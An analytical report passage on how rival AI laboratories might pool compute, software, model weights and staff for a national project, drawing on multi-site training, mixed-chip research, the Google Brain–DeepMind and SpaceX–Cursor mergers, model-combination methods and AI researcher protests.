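Companies have already split frontier runs among sites without using DiLoCo. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, told DCD, a trade publication, that Google trained the first Gemini Ultra at several sites. Each group of 4,096 TPUs held one copy of the model, according to Lockwood, and the groups exchanged updates synchronously. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* notes that Google later split Gemini 2.5's training among nearby buildings, and argues that very large runs don't have to be in one place. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 in several data centres at once. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 in several.

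The main reason to train one model across separate sites is electricity. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that power and cooling limits are pushing the largest clusters beyond a single data centre. According to *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, published by Microsoft, the company has linked sites in those two places, over 1,000 km apart, so that they can support one training job. But Microsoft hasn't named a frontier model that it trained this way.

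Training a model over longer distances requires changes to the training setup as well as better cables. Meta's buildings for Llama 4 were fairly close together, and almost all messages between them arrived within 85 microseconds. Li and colleagues expect delays of up to several milliseconds between regions more than 200 km apart, with much less bandwidth per chip. On a test system with up to 500 km of fibre on spools, they could train up to 65 percent faster than with Meta's existing settings by changing how they divided and scheduled the work. A merged project that connected two companies' sites but kept the old settings might therefore waste a lot of its compute.

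The state carrier China Telecom has tried longer links with fewer chips. It trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs spread over 120 km and kept more than 95 percent of the efficiency of a single site, according to MEA Tech Watch's *China Telecom Deploys 800G/λ and C+L Technologies to Power Distributed Training*. It later used the same number of GPUs over 500 km, as Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training* reports. Using more chips makes this harder. A model's gradient is just as large with 100,000 chips as with 1,024, but the larger cluster finishes a batch of the same size much sooner, so the link has less time to carry the gradient.

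In each of the frontier runs, one company controlled every site and could use its own software throughout. These runs show that distance need not prevent a joint training run, but they leave open whether two companies could connect their clusters.

### What differs between chips

A kernel is a small program that makes a chip carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Engineers tune the important kernels for a chip's circuits and memory, so a fast kernel for an Nvidia GPU won't run on a TPU. Compilers, which turn general code into chip instructions, also differ from chip to chip. Nvidia's chips use CUDA, Huawei's use CANN, Google's TPUs use the XLA compiler, and Amazon's Trainium chips use the Neuron software kit.

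The chips also handle numbers differently. Huawei's Ascend 910 series lacks built-in support for the 8-bit format that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model on Nvidia chips. Even when two chips use the same format, they may add numbers in a different order and get different answers. In a common 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so adding 1 twice gives 2,048, while adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. One such difference is harmless, but a training run performs so many additions that engineers have to check whether the differences build up.

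*H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of different chips at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute. The team trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each of four unnamed chips and compared the results with a run on Nvidia's A100. The models' measured error differed from that of the A100 run by 0.4 to 1.2 percent on average, within the team's limit of 1.5 percent. The test is reasonable, though a full run has many thousands of steps.

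Differences in chip speed can waste a lot of compute. If half the chips in a cluster are twice as fast as the rest and every chip gets the same amount of work, the fast ones are idle for half of each step, and the cluster delivers two thirds of what it could. Giving the fast chips twice as much work fixes this, but only if they have enough memory. One of the Shanghai team's chips had over one and a half times the A100's computing power but only 32 gigabytes of memory. On a model with 100 billion parameters, it processed 99.5 tokens a second, while a slower chip with twice the memory processed 143.7.

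The chips also need a way to exchange results. Nvidia's communication library works only with Nvidia chips and AMD's only with AMD chips. General libraries can connect them by copying everything through the memory of ordinary processors, which is slow. *HetCCL* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), from Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and other institutions, presents a library that moves data directly between different makers' chips. It achieved 17 to 19 times the bandwidth of Gloo, one of the general libraries. Training steps for models with 3 and 8 billion parameters became only 9 and 17 percent faster, because calculation took up most of the training time for these small models.

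### How well mixed chips work together

The Shanghai experiment is among the most informative because it trained the model with 100 billion parameters on 1,024 chips of four kinds, 256 of each. Tang and colleagues found that the mixed cluster reached 104 percent of the combined speed of the four groups running separately. It exceeded 100 percent because the team assigned the early layers, which need more memory, to the chips with plenty of it and had the others do more calculation.

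But that result needed a batch four times as large as the one each group had used alone. Bigger batches keep a pipeline busy, but beyond some size the model learns less from each token, so a project can't enlarge them indefinitely. With the smaller batch, the mixed cluster reached only 77 percent, while a cluster with only three of the four kinds of chip reached 90 percent. By these figures, adding the last 256 chips raised total speed by only about 38 percent of what those chips achieved alone. A national project that used every available chip, as Aschenbrenner wanted, could gain similarly little from the least suitable ones.

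In *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026), Hu, Jia and colleagues at the company Zettabyte AI trained models on eight Nvidia chips and eight AMD chips together. They reached 98 percent of Nvidia-only speed on one model and 94 percent on another, apparently counted per chip. The two chips were nearly equal in speed to begin with, since an AMD-only machine was only a few percent slower than the mixed one. The team put the different chips in separate pipeline stages and gave the AMD chips fewer layers. Training often froze during development and took a lot of debugging to stabilize, though the two makers' libraries look similar to a programmer.

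Google has trained a model on a mix of two generations of its own TPUs. The slowest groups of chips were 18 percent behind the fastest, and Google added another 10 percent of variation. When every group had to wait for the slowest, the system did useful work only 84 percent of the time. Without waiting, it was busy all the time, but the model's average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7 percent. Giving late groups a short grace period restored nearly all the quality and kept the chips busy. The model had only 2 billion parameters, and both chips came from one maker and used one software stack, which made them easier to mix than TPUs and Nvidia chips.

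Much of this research is Chinese, probably because export controls limit how many of the best Nvidia chips Chinese companies can buy. *ETH* (2026) tests ways of dividing models with up to 175 billion parameters among different versions of Huawei's Ascend 910B. *Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the National University of Defense Technology and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, deals with asynchronous training across clusters with different chips. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书*, a white paper on pooling compute for training, that putting 10,000 or 100,000 chips into one cluster would create serious technical and energy problems. China may therefore have more practice with mixed clusters, though American companies need them less.

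### Anthropic's three kinds of chip

Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs, which is the best evidence that a frontier laboratory can keep its software working on three very different chips. But Anthropic hasn't said that it ever combined them to train a single model. A company can use several kinds of chip without mixing them in one run, for example by training one model on Trainium, experimenting on TPUs and serving customers on all three.

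Supporting several chips also takes continuous work. In September 2025, Anthropic described a fault that occurred only on TPUs. Some calculations for choosing Claude's next token used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could identify different tokens as the most probable. A change to the code then exposed a compiler fault that sometimes dropped the most probable token. Customers got worse answers for more than a week before engineers removed the change from the first affected model. In a training run, such a fault could damage the weights before anyone noticed.

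In an American merger, Google would bring software for TPUs, and OpenAI would bring software mainly for Nvidia chips. The project could give up some of the hardware, port one company's code, or start from Anthropic's code, which already runs on both. The last option looks technically quickest, though Google's and OpenAI's engineers might not accept it.

### Moving software to another chip

Even the maker of a chip may have to write a lot of new software before anyone can train on it. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Intel's engineers developed their own training library to train language models on Aurora, a supercomputer with 127,488 Intel GPU units. AMD released its MI300X chip in December 2023, but the first large study of training a mixture-of-experts model entirely on AMD hardware, *Training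 Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues, 2025), came out nearly two years later. Adapting the software to AMD's chips may have taken much less time than that, but few people had tried it.

DeepSeek fared worse. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had failed to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers helping on site, and had gone back to Nvidia chips for training. It kept the Ascend chips for running the model, which puts less strain on the network and software than training does.

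A common software layer could reduce this work. Most researchers write their code in PyTorch, an open-source framework that runs on many chips, but its speed on each chip depends on the maker's kernels. The Shanghai AI Laboratory built a version that lets a programmer switch to any chip it supports by adding one line of code. To do this, the laboratory had to standardise more than 300 operations and check their accuracy on every chip. In the United States, Google has been working with Meta to make PyTorch run better on TPUs, mainly so that Nvidia's customers can switch more easily.

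Chinese companies formed two alliances for similar reasons in July 2025, during the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The model developer StepFun announced the Model-Chip Ecosystem Innovation Alliance, whose members include the chip designers Huawei, Biren, Moore Threads and Enflame. The other alliance, under the Shanghai chamber of commerce, brought together model developers such as SenseTime and MiniMax with the chipmakers MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX. A month later, DeepSeek adopted a number format that it said would suit upcoming Chinese chips, and Huawei promised to make CANN open source.

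These moves make it easier to design models and chips for each other, but they haven't produced one software stack. Huanqiu's *上海人工智能实验室发布《超节点技术体系白皮书》*, an article about a 2026 white paper from the Shanghai laboratory, warns that developers must repeat their work for each platform if chipmakers' software is incompatible. Wang Hui, who leads the laboratory's DeepLink project for mixed-chip training, called the Chinese efforts relatively scattered and wanted a common framework. The chipmakers have mixed motives because a common layer helps them win customers from Nvidia but also makes it easier for those customers to switch to another Chinese maker.

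### How far AI can speed up the move

AI models can now do much of the work of writing fast kernels. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly writes and tests code, achieved a 23 percent speedup in an important kernel used to train Gemini. Google said optimizing kernels this way took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort.

There is similar evidence for Huawei's Ascend chips. Clark's *Import AI 482* describes AscendGYM, a test from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute in which AI models try to speed up kernels for these chips without making the kernels inaccurate. Claude Opus 5 did best, followed by GPT-5.6 and the Chinese model GLM-5.3. So a Chinese project could use a Chinese model for this work, though an American project could expect a little more help from an American model.

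AscendGYM starts with a kernel that already works, so it doesn't measure how fast AI could port a whole training system. AI could probably write most of the code for that quickly too. But engineers would still have to run the system on thousands of chips to find freezes and rounding problems, some of which may appear only after days of training. A port that once took a year might now take a few months, although that is a guess. A project in a hurry would have good reason to leave each cluster on the software it already has.

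### Giving each cluster its own job

Many of these problems disappear if the clusters don't have to train the same model in step. Meta's scheduling system, MAST, treats data centres in different regions as one pool but places each whole job in one region, according to Verda's *Datacenter-as-a-Computer (DaaC) and the Path to Global-DaaC for LLM Training*. Cheng and Dong (2026) report in *上海人工智能实验室发布超智融合算力平台 破解科研算力孤岛难题* that a DeepLink platform for scientific work now connects China's main supercomputing and AI computing centres, so that it can schedule work among them.

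A merged project could run its main training on the biggest uniform cluster and use the other clusters for research. Researchers need a lot of compute to compare designs and data before a big run, and outside estimates suggest that OpenAI spent most of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and unreleased models. Most experiments fit easily on one site. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's Atlanta site could do 23 GPT-4-scale runs every month.

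Other clusters could generate training data. Each would need a copy of an existing model and software to run it, and that software is much easier to port than a training system. The clusters would send back text. A billion tokens is about 4 gigabytes, which a 5-gigabit-per-second link carries in under seven seconds.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, can also be split easily between sites. One cluster updates the weights while others run copies of the model, attempt the tasks and return the results. In 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 32 billion parameters this way, with contributors in many places. For a model with a trillion parameters, the main cluster would have to send out 2 terabytes whenever it released new weights. That takes 16 seconds at 1 terabit per second, and the other clusters can keep working with slightly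 old weights in the meantime. Differences in rounding can still lead a TPU and an Nvidia chip to assign slightly different probabilities to the same answer, but engineers can correct for much of the difference.

If a government wanted results within months, this plan would probably be better than a single training run across everyone's machines. It would use most of the compute, and each company could keep its own software. The companies would still have to agree on whose cluster trains the main model, since its owner would get the newest weights first while the others worked to improve them. They would also have to trust every site with a copy of the weights. The specialists Harris and Harris consulted doubted that existing data centres could protect them.

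## The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind: combining teams, code and model weights

Companies that merged their AI laboratories would have to choose one leader, one code base and one model to continue. Google faced those choices in April 2023, when it combined Google Brain and DeepMind. This is the best-documented merger of two frontier teams, and it produced a joint model in under eight months. But Google already owned both laboratories, so it avoided most of the legal and financial obstacles that rivals would face.

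### Two laboratories that competed for the same chips

Jeff Dean and others founded Google Brain inside Google in 2011. DeepMind began in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million, according to The Next Web. DeepMind kept its own management and spent years negotiating for more legal independence, without success.

The two groups did much of the same work. In 2022 Brain trained PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, while DeepMind was building its own language models, including Gopher and Chinchilla. Dean told Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, that he wrote a one-page memo saying "we were being stupid by fragmenting our resources."

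Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google's leaders feared for its search business. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, quotes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, on the shortage that followed: "Even someone like Google didn't have enough compute" for two frontier projects. A country short of chips could make the same argument for merging its laboratories, and China currently fits that description better than the United States.

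### From the announcement to Gemini

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the merger on 20 April 2023. Hassabis wrote in a note to staff, published the same day, that he would lead the new unit (Google DeepMind, 2023). Koray Kavukcuoglu of DeepMind would lead a scientific board with members from both sides, and Zoubin Ghahramani, who had run Brain, would report to Kavukcuoglu. Dean became chief scientist. DeepMind's people therefore got most of the leadership positions, although the merged laboratory was more firmly part of Google than DeepMind had been.

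The choice of software was fairly easy because the two groups had been converging for years. DeepMind switched to Google's TensorFlow framework in 2016, and by 2020 many of its researchers were using JAX, a newer framework that Google had also developed. Gemini, the first joint model, used JAX together with Pathways, a system that lets one program direct thousands of TPUs. Brain had already trained PaLM with Pathways on 6,144 TPUs. Pichai later said that he had wanted "a core model and a core infrastructure team" for the whole company, according to a clip in *Does Google even want to win at AI?*

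The merged laboratory trained Gemini from scratch instead of trying to combine the weights of PaLM and Chinchilla. Dean and DeepMind's Oriol Vinyals were the technical leads. On 10 May 2023 Pichai said that Gemini was in training, and Google's products ran on PaLM 2 in the meantime. On 6 December Google announced three sizes of the model and put the middle one, Pro, into its chatbot. It released the largest, Ultra, to customers on 8 February 2024.

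The first joint model came seven and a half months after the merger, and the best one just over nine and a half months after it. The real time was longer, because coordination had begun in the "recent months" before the announcement, according to Hassabis's note. If the joint work began in February or March, the first release took nine or ten months.

Gemini Ultra brought Google roughly level with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month before the merger. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, Ultra scored 83.7 percent and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent when each saw five sample questions first. Google advertised a score of 90 percent, which it got by having the model answer each question 32 times. Nobody knows how soon Brain or DeepMind would have matched GPT-4 alone, so the case is better evidence of how long a merger takes than of how much it helps.

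### Why it was easier than merging rivals

Pichai could order the merger because Alphabet, Google's parent company, owned all of both laboratories. Nobody had to set a price or win a shareholder vote, and there was no antitrust review. Since *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), American courts have treated a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary as a single business, which can't conspire with itself under section 1 of the Sherman Act. Researchers could share unpublished methods with each other without giving anything to a competitor.

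Alphabet also already paid the staff of both groups, whereas a merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would have to convert two sets of employee shares into one, and a researcher who disliked the exchange rate could leave for a third company. Both of Google's groups trained on TPUs, so neither had to move its training system to a different kind of chip.

Even with those advantages, Google needed seven and a half months. Rival firms would need extra time for negotiations, legal work and possibly a change of software. They could save time by continuing to train one company's existing model, which Google chose not to do, and today's AI models would write much of the new code. Google's time is therefore a reasonable starting point for estimating how long a merged project would need to train a new model from scratch, but it isn't a minimum.

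### Friction three years later

In April 2024, a year after the merger, Pichai moved the remaining groups that built AI models into Google DeepMind, according to *Google squashes AI teams together in push for fresh models* (2024). Around the same time, people inside the laboratory described fatigue as the lab shifted from research to products, according to *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*, PYMNTS's summary of a Bloomberg story.

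The best accounts of the friction come from August 2026, when Google reorganised the laboratory again. Hassabis became chairman, and Kavukcuoglu took over, reporting directly to Pichai, as Pichai announced in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Dean and Vinyals left to found a company. CTech's *Sergey Brin is pushing Google to go all in on Gemini* reports Reuters interviews with seven people familiar with Gemini's development. Two said that a shortage of compute and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left coding with too few resources. Another said that Google's cloud business had been arguing with DeepMind over TPUs.

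For *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) spoke to one former and three current employees. By then Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed several release dates. In one week in June, Google had lost Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Gemini, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein model AlphaFold, to Anthropic. The employees blamed departures on burnout, better offers elsewhere and the chance to own shares in a laboratory before it went public. London staff also resented what they saw as a transfer of power to California, though Google denied that power was shifting.

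It would be unfair to blame the 2023 merger for all of this, since rivals were recruiting aggressively from everyone and Google has since returned to the front with Gemini 4. The arguments over chips and among Gemini's many leaders are more relevant to a national project. They went on for years even though Google had one chief executive who could settle them. A project with three or four founding companies would begin with more leaders, each backed by a company.

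### SpaceX, xAI and Cursor

Elon Musk has carried out two of the largest AI combinations since then. The first, SpaceX's acquisition of xAI on 2 February 2026, was more of a financial rescue than a merger of laboratories. Musk owned both companies (Tamsut, 2026, *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*). Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described xAI as having billions of dollars of debt and little revenue. SpaceX had money but no frontier model, so there was no second research team to combine with xAI's.

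By 28 March, all eleven of Musk's xAI co-founders had reportedly left (The Next Web, *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company*, 2026). Fortune's mid-March count (2026) implies that at least six of them left after the deal. About a dozen senior engineers had also gone, which stalled the company's biggest project. The merger probably wasn't the main cause, since several founders had quit long before February and Musk said that xAI "was not built right first time around". But the departures show that a merged company can keep its chips and model weights and still lose the people who led its research.

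SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, is a closer comparison because the two companies had different owners. On 21 April SpaceX announced that it would work with Cursor on AI models. Cursor gave SpaceX the right either to buy it later in the year for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for the joint work (posts by SpaceX, 2026). SpaceX decided to buy on 16 June and completed the deal on 14 August, after regulators approved it (The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*).

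The two companies began training together before the purchase. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026) dates their first joint model to 8 July, eleven weeks after the partnership began and five weeks before the sale closed. That was quick, but SpaceX supplied a model that was already well advanced. In a 25 May post that Gizmodo (2026) reproduced, Musk wrote that a base model with 1.5 trillion parameters had finished training, with "a lot of Cursor data" in a supplementary stage.

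| | Brain and DeepMind | xAI and SpaceX | Cursor and SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 20 April 2023 | 2 February 2026 | 21 April 2026 |
| **Owners before** | Alphabet owned both | Musk controlled both | Separate |
| **What they combined** | Two frontier research teams | A laboratory and a rocket company's money | A laboratory's chips and base model with a coding company's data and staff |
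| **First joint model** | Gemini 1.0, 6 December 2023 | None, since only one side made models | Grok 4.5, 8 July 2026 |
| **Time** | 7½ months | Not applicable | 11 weeks |

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that SpaceX's chart showed Grok 4.5 ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks. Grok 4.6 came out two days before the purchase closed, and Cursor called it an early look at what the companies could build together. The mtslive newsletter *8/14* ranked Grok 4.6 behind only three models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

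However, SpaceX lacked Cursor's customers and records of how programmers work, and Cursor lacked SpaceX's stock of accelerators, one of the largest in the world. Two leading laboratories would overlap much more, with two heads of training and two nearly interchangeable models. Regulators would also scrutinize a merger of direct competitors more closely.

Cursor's contract with OpenAI, one of its suppliers, allowed OpenAI to cancel after a change of ownership. Two weeks after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI said it would use that right because it didn't trust Musk's companies to keep to its terms (OpenAI, *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, 2026). OpenAI set a cutoff of 12 November but later extended it without naming a new date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). SpaceX kept Cursor's tool but renamed it Grok Build on 30 November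 (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). Laboratories' contracts with cloud companies may have similar clauses, which a merger planner would need to find early.

Rivals can also use each other's chips without merging. The Next Web reports that Anthropic agreed in May to pay SpaceX roughly $15 billion a year for computing, and that Google has a similar arrangement. Both companies compete with SpaceX's Grok. These commercial contracts amount to shared access on a far larger scale than anything in the Genesis Mission.

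### Why averaging two models fails

Google trained a new model in 2023 because it had no good way to combine its existing models, which differed in size. Even models with the same design usually can't be combined by averaging their weights if their training started from different random weights.

Suppose, for example, that a model has only two units. Each unit multiplies the input by one weight, changes the product to zero if it is negative, and multiplies the result by a second weight. The model's answer is the sum of the two units' outputs.

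| | Unit 1 weights | Unit 2 weights | Answer when the input is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 1 and 1 | −1 and −1 | 3 |
| **Model B** | −1 and −1 | 1 and 1 | 3 |
| **Average of A and B** | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

Models A and B both return whatever number they receive, using the same two units in the opposite order. Averaging their weights cancels out both units. Ten units can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders, and a frontier model has many layers with thousands of units each.

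Researchers can sometimes undo the shuffling. In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa reordered the units of one image-recognition network to match another before averaging the two networks' weights. For some networks, the averaged network worked as well as the originals, but only when both had the same design and unusually wide layers. Nobody has done this with two companies' frontier models, which differ in far more than the order of their units.

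Averaging does work for models fine-tuned from the same starting weights, because their units still correspond. Wortsman and colleagues tested this in *Model soups* (2022) with 72 fine-tuned versions of one image model. The best single version classified 80.4 percent of test images correctly. Averaging all 72 gave 80.0 percent, but adding versions to the average only if they helped gave 81.0 percent. Meta averaged fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 in a similar way. DiLoCo relies on the same fact, since every site begins each round from identical weights.

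The averaged model needs no extra compute to run, but the gain of 0.6 points is small. A merged project could average the weights of its own teams' models once they had all adopted one base model, but it couldn't combine Claude and Gemini this way because they don't share one.

### Choosing, distilling and routing

The simplest alternative is to pick the best model and continue training it. Cursor did this in March 2026 with Composer 2, which it built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A Cursor employee said that about a quarter of the pretraining (the long first stage of training on general data) came from Moonshot's model, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026). Cursor did the rest itself, so starting from Moonshot's model saved it perhaps a quarter of the work.

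Distillation can carry some abilities from the models that lose. For each word, the old model (the teacher) gives every possible next token a probability p, and the new model (the student) gives it a probability q. Training then reduces

loss = −Σ p × log q,

which is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A competitor who only has access to an interface usually sees the chosen words and must train on those. A merged project would hold the weights and could use all the probabilities, which carry more information per word. Different models cut text into different tokens, however, so engineers first have to match up the two vocabularies.

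Distillation works best when the teacher is much stronger than the student. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained Qwen, a 32-billion-parameter model from its rival Alibaba, on about 800,000 examples, mostly from its own R1 model. The student solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 47 percent when DeepSeek trained the same model by reinforcement learning alone. The gain is smaller when the teacher and student are similar in strength. *FuseLLM* (2024) distilled Llama 2 and two other 7-billion-parameter models into Llama 2, which raised its average on 27 difficult tasks from 39.7 to 41.8 percent, compared with 40.4 percent after ordinary extra training on the same text. Combining models from three leading American laboratories would be closer to the second case, except in skills where one laboratory is far ahead.

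A company can also keep all the models and route each question to the one most likely to answer it well. In 2024 the RouteLLM project trained routers to choose between GPT-4 and a cheaper open model. On a conversation test, the routers kept 95 percent of GPT-4's quality at less than a sixth of the cost, with smaller savings on tests of knowledge and mathematics. That makes routing useful for serving customers, and a merged project could probably set it up within weeks.

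Routing can't help with a question that every model gets wrong. If two models each answer 80 percent of questions correctly and both fail on the same 15 percent, a perfect router would reach 85 percent, and a real one would score lower. Combining several models' answers has similar limits. Together AI, a cloud company, reported in 2024 that a group of open models that revised each other's drafts beat GPT-4o on a test of following instructions. In 2025, a Princeton team found that combining several answers from the single best model scored 6.6 points higher than mixing models. Mixing did worse because the weaker models' mistakes lowered the score more than their variety raised it.

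Data and training recipes may be more useful than the old weights. *DataComp-LM* (2024) tested ways of filtering web text. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the best selection scored 6.6 points higher on MMLU than the previous best model with public data, using 40 percent less compute. Cursor's records also seem to have helped Grok, though SpaceX changed other things at the same time. Laboratories that pooled their data and their lists of failed experiments would benefit even if they kept only one of their old models.

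### Weights that anyone can download

Many Chinese developers already share their weights with competitors by publishing them. Alibaba has released the full version of Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, mtslive reports. Any rival can fine-tune or distil such a model without asking, within the terms of its licence, and DeepSeek's work with Qwen shows that rivals do. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot welcomed Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 and said it was covered by an authorised commercial partnership.

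Chinese companies sometimes withhold weights or delay publishing them. Alibaba didn't publish the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025. In August 2026 Z.ai (Zhipu's international name) said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work, because the model had become much better at hacking. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the weights of their best models. A government order to combine weights would therefore change less in China than in the United States, where each laboratory would get the weights of its rivals' best models for the first time. American companies can also download the Chinese weights, as Cursor did, so publication gives Chinese companies no exclusive advantage.

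Published weights leave out much of what a rival would need to make the next model. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* lists the model's finished weights but reports that no base weights or training code were found. Base weights are the model's weights before developers train it to follow instructions and carry out tasks, and they are often a better starting point for a different kind of training. Developers also tend to withhold their training data and the optimizer's running averages, which are usually one or two extra numbers per weight that make it easier to resume a training run where it stopped.

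Cursor had been building on Moonshot's published model, but after it joined forces with SpaceX, it began training new models from scratch, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. For that it needed SpaceX's chips and engineers who knew how to run them, which Moonshot's model didn't provide.

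## When AI researchers refuse: staff protests from Google in 2018 to the laboratories in 2026

A government that took a copy of a laboratory's weights would still need people to train the next model, and they could resign. AI researchers have organised against their employers several times since 2018, and sometimes won. None of those protests concerned a merger or a national project, so they are no basis for predicting how many researchers would refuse to join one. They do give some idea of what researchers object to and how much their objections harm an employer.

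### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, under a programme called Project Maven. Fortune (2018) reported that more than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and at least a dozen resigned. On 1 June 2018, about two months after the letter became public, the head of Google's cloud business told her staff that the company would finish the contract in March 2019 and not seek another. Fewer than 5 percent of the roughly 85,000 people then employed by Google's parent company had signed the letter.

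The protesters' victory was narrow. The Intercept (2018) noted that Google had not promised to avoid other military AI contracts. A week later the company published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and that October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. But Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work, so the programme continued without Google.

Google then returned to military and government work in stages. In 2021 it joined Amazon in Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to provide cloud services to Israel. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract forbids either company from cutting off particular parts of the Israeli government. In December 2022 Google won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. It fired about 50 people after sit-ins against Nimbus in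 April 2024, and in February 2025 it dropped its pledge on weapons.

### Most of OpenAI threatens to leave

OpenAI's staff won a much bigger fight in November 2023. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday. By Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs. Altman had his job back by the end of Tuesday.

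This suggests that nearly all of a laboratory's staff might move within days if their leader goes too and the new employer has chips and money. A national project that recruited the chief executives first could benefit from the same loyalty. But the OpenAI employees were defending their company and its leader, and many also had money at stake because OpenAI was preparing a share sale that valued it at $86 billion. They never had to carry out their threat to leave. A government that removed a popular leader or made the staff's shares worthless could face the same threat that OpenAI's board did.

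### The 2026 Pentagon dispute

When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February 2026, employees of rival companies took Anthropic's side. More than 200 people at Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter by 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", argued that the Pentagon was using each company's fear that the others would give in. Nearly 900 people had signed by 10 March. More than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic (Nolan, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, 2026).

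OpenAI's management had already signed its own deal. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's hardware and robotics work, resigned over it. Altman later apologised for how the deal had come about and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it, but the company kept the contract.

In April 2026, hundreds of Google's AI researchers signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified military work (Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026)). The letter had close to 600 signatures when news of a likely deal leaked, and later about 1,000. Google still signed the deal, which allowed use for "any lawful" purpose, and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, had lobbied against the deal for two months and made his case to Dean over lunch. He later left and described the attempt in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*.

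The 1,000 signatures gathered in 2026 achieved less than the 4,000 gathered in 2018, partly because the signers were a far smaller share of Alphabet's workforce, which had more than doubled. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), current and former employees said that layoffs had made people more cautious, that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists protesters used in 2018, and that some staff hadn't heard of the contract. Google could also point out that its competitors had accepted similar terms, while the one company that refused was on a blacklist.

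Staff continued to resign in small numbers. A Google director left in June, saying that management had lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026). In October two DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned over the company's military work. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed unable to veto how the Pentagon used its AI, according to a summary by the Chinese news site Guancha (2026).

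Liguori's case suggests that giving reluctant researchers civilian tasks may not keep them. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported that she left over existing military contracts, not fears about future AI. Her own project was about saving energy on the electricity grid, work that Breese reports she came to call "building the nice face of the devil". A national project with a military purpose would probably lose some people like her, whatever tasks it gave them.

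The dispute shows that researchers at competing companies will organise quickly, and that many object to specific uses of their work, such as domestic surveillance and weapons without human control. It is weaker evidence of how they would respond to a project that avoided those uses. Most signatories stayed in their jobs after the companies ignored their letters.

### Asking Washington for help

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for more government involvement. It requested that Washington back work with other countries on technical methods and rules for controlling how fast automated AI development moves. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, reprinted it in full. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic and signed it.)

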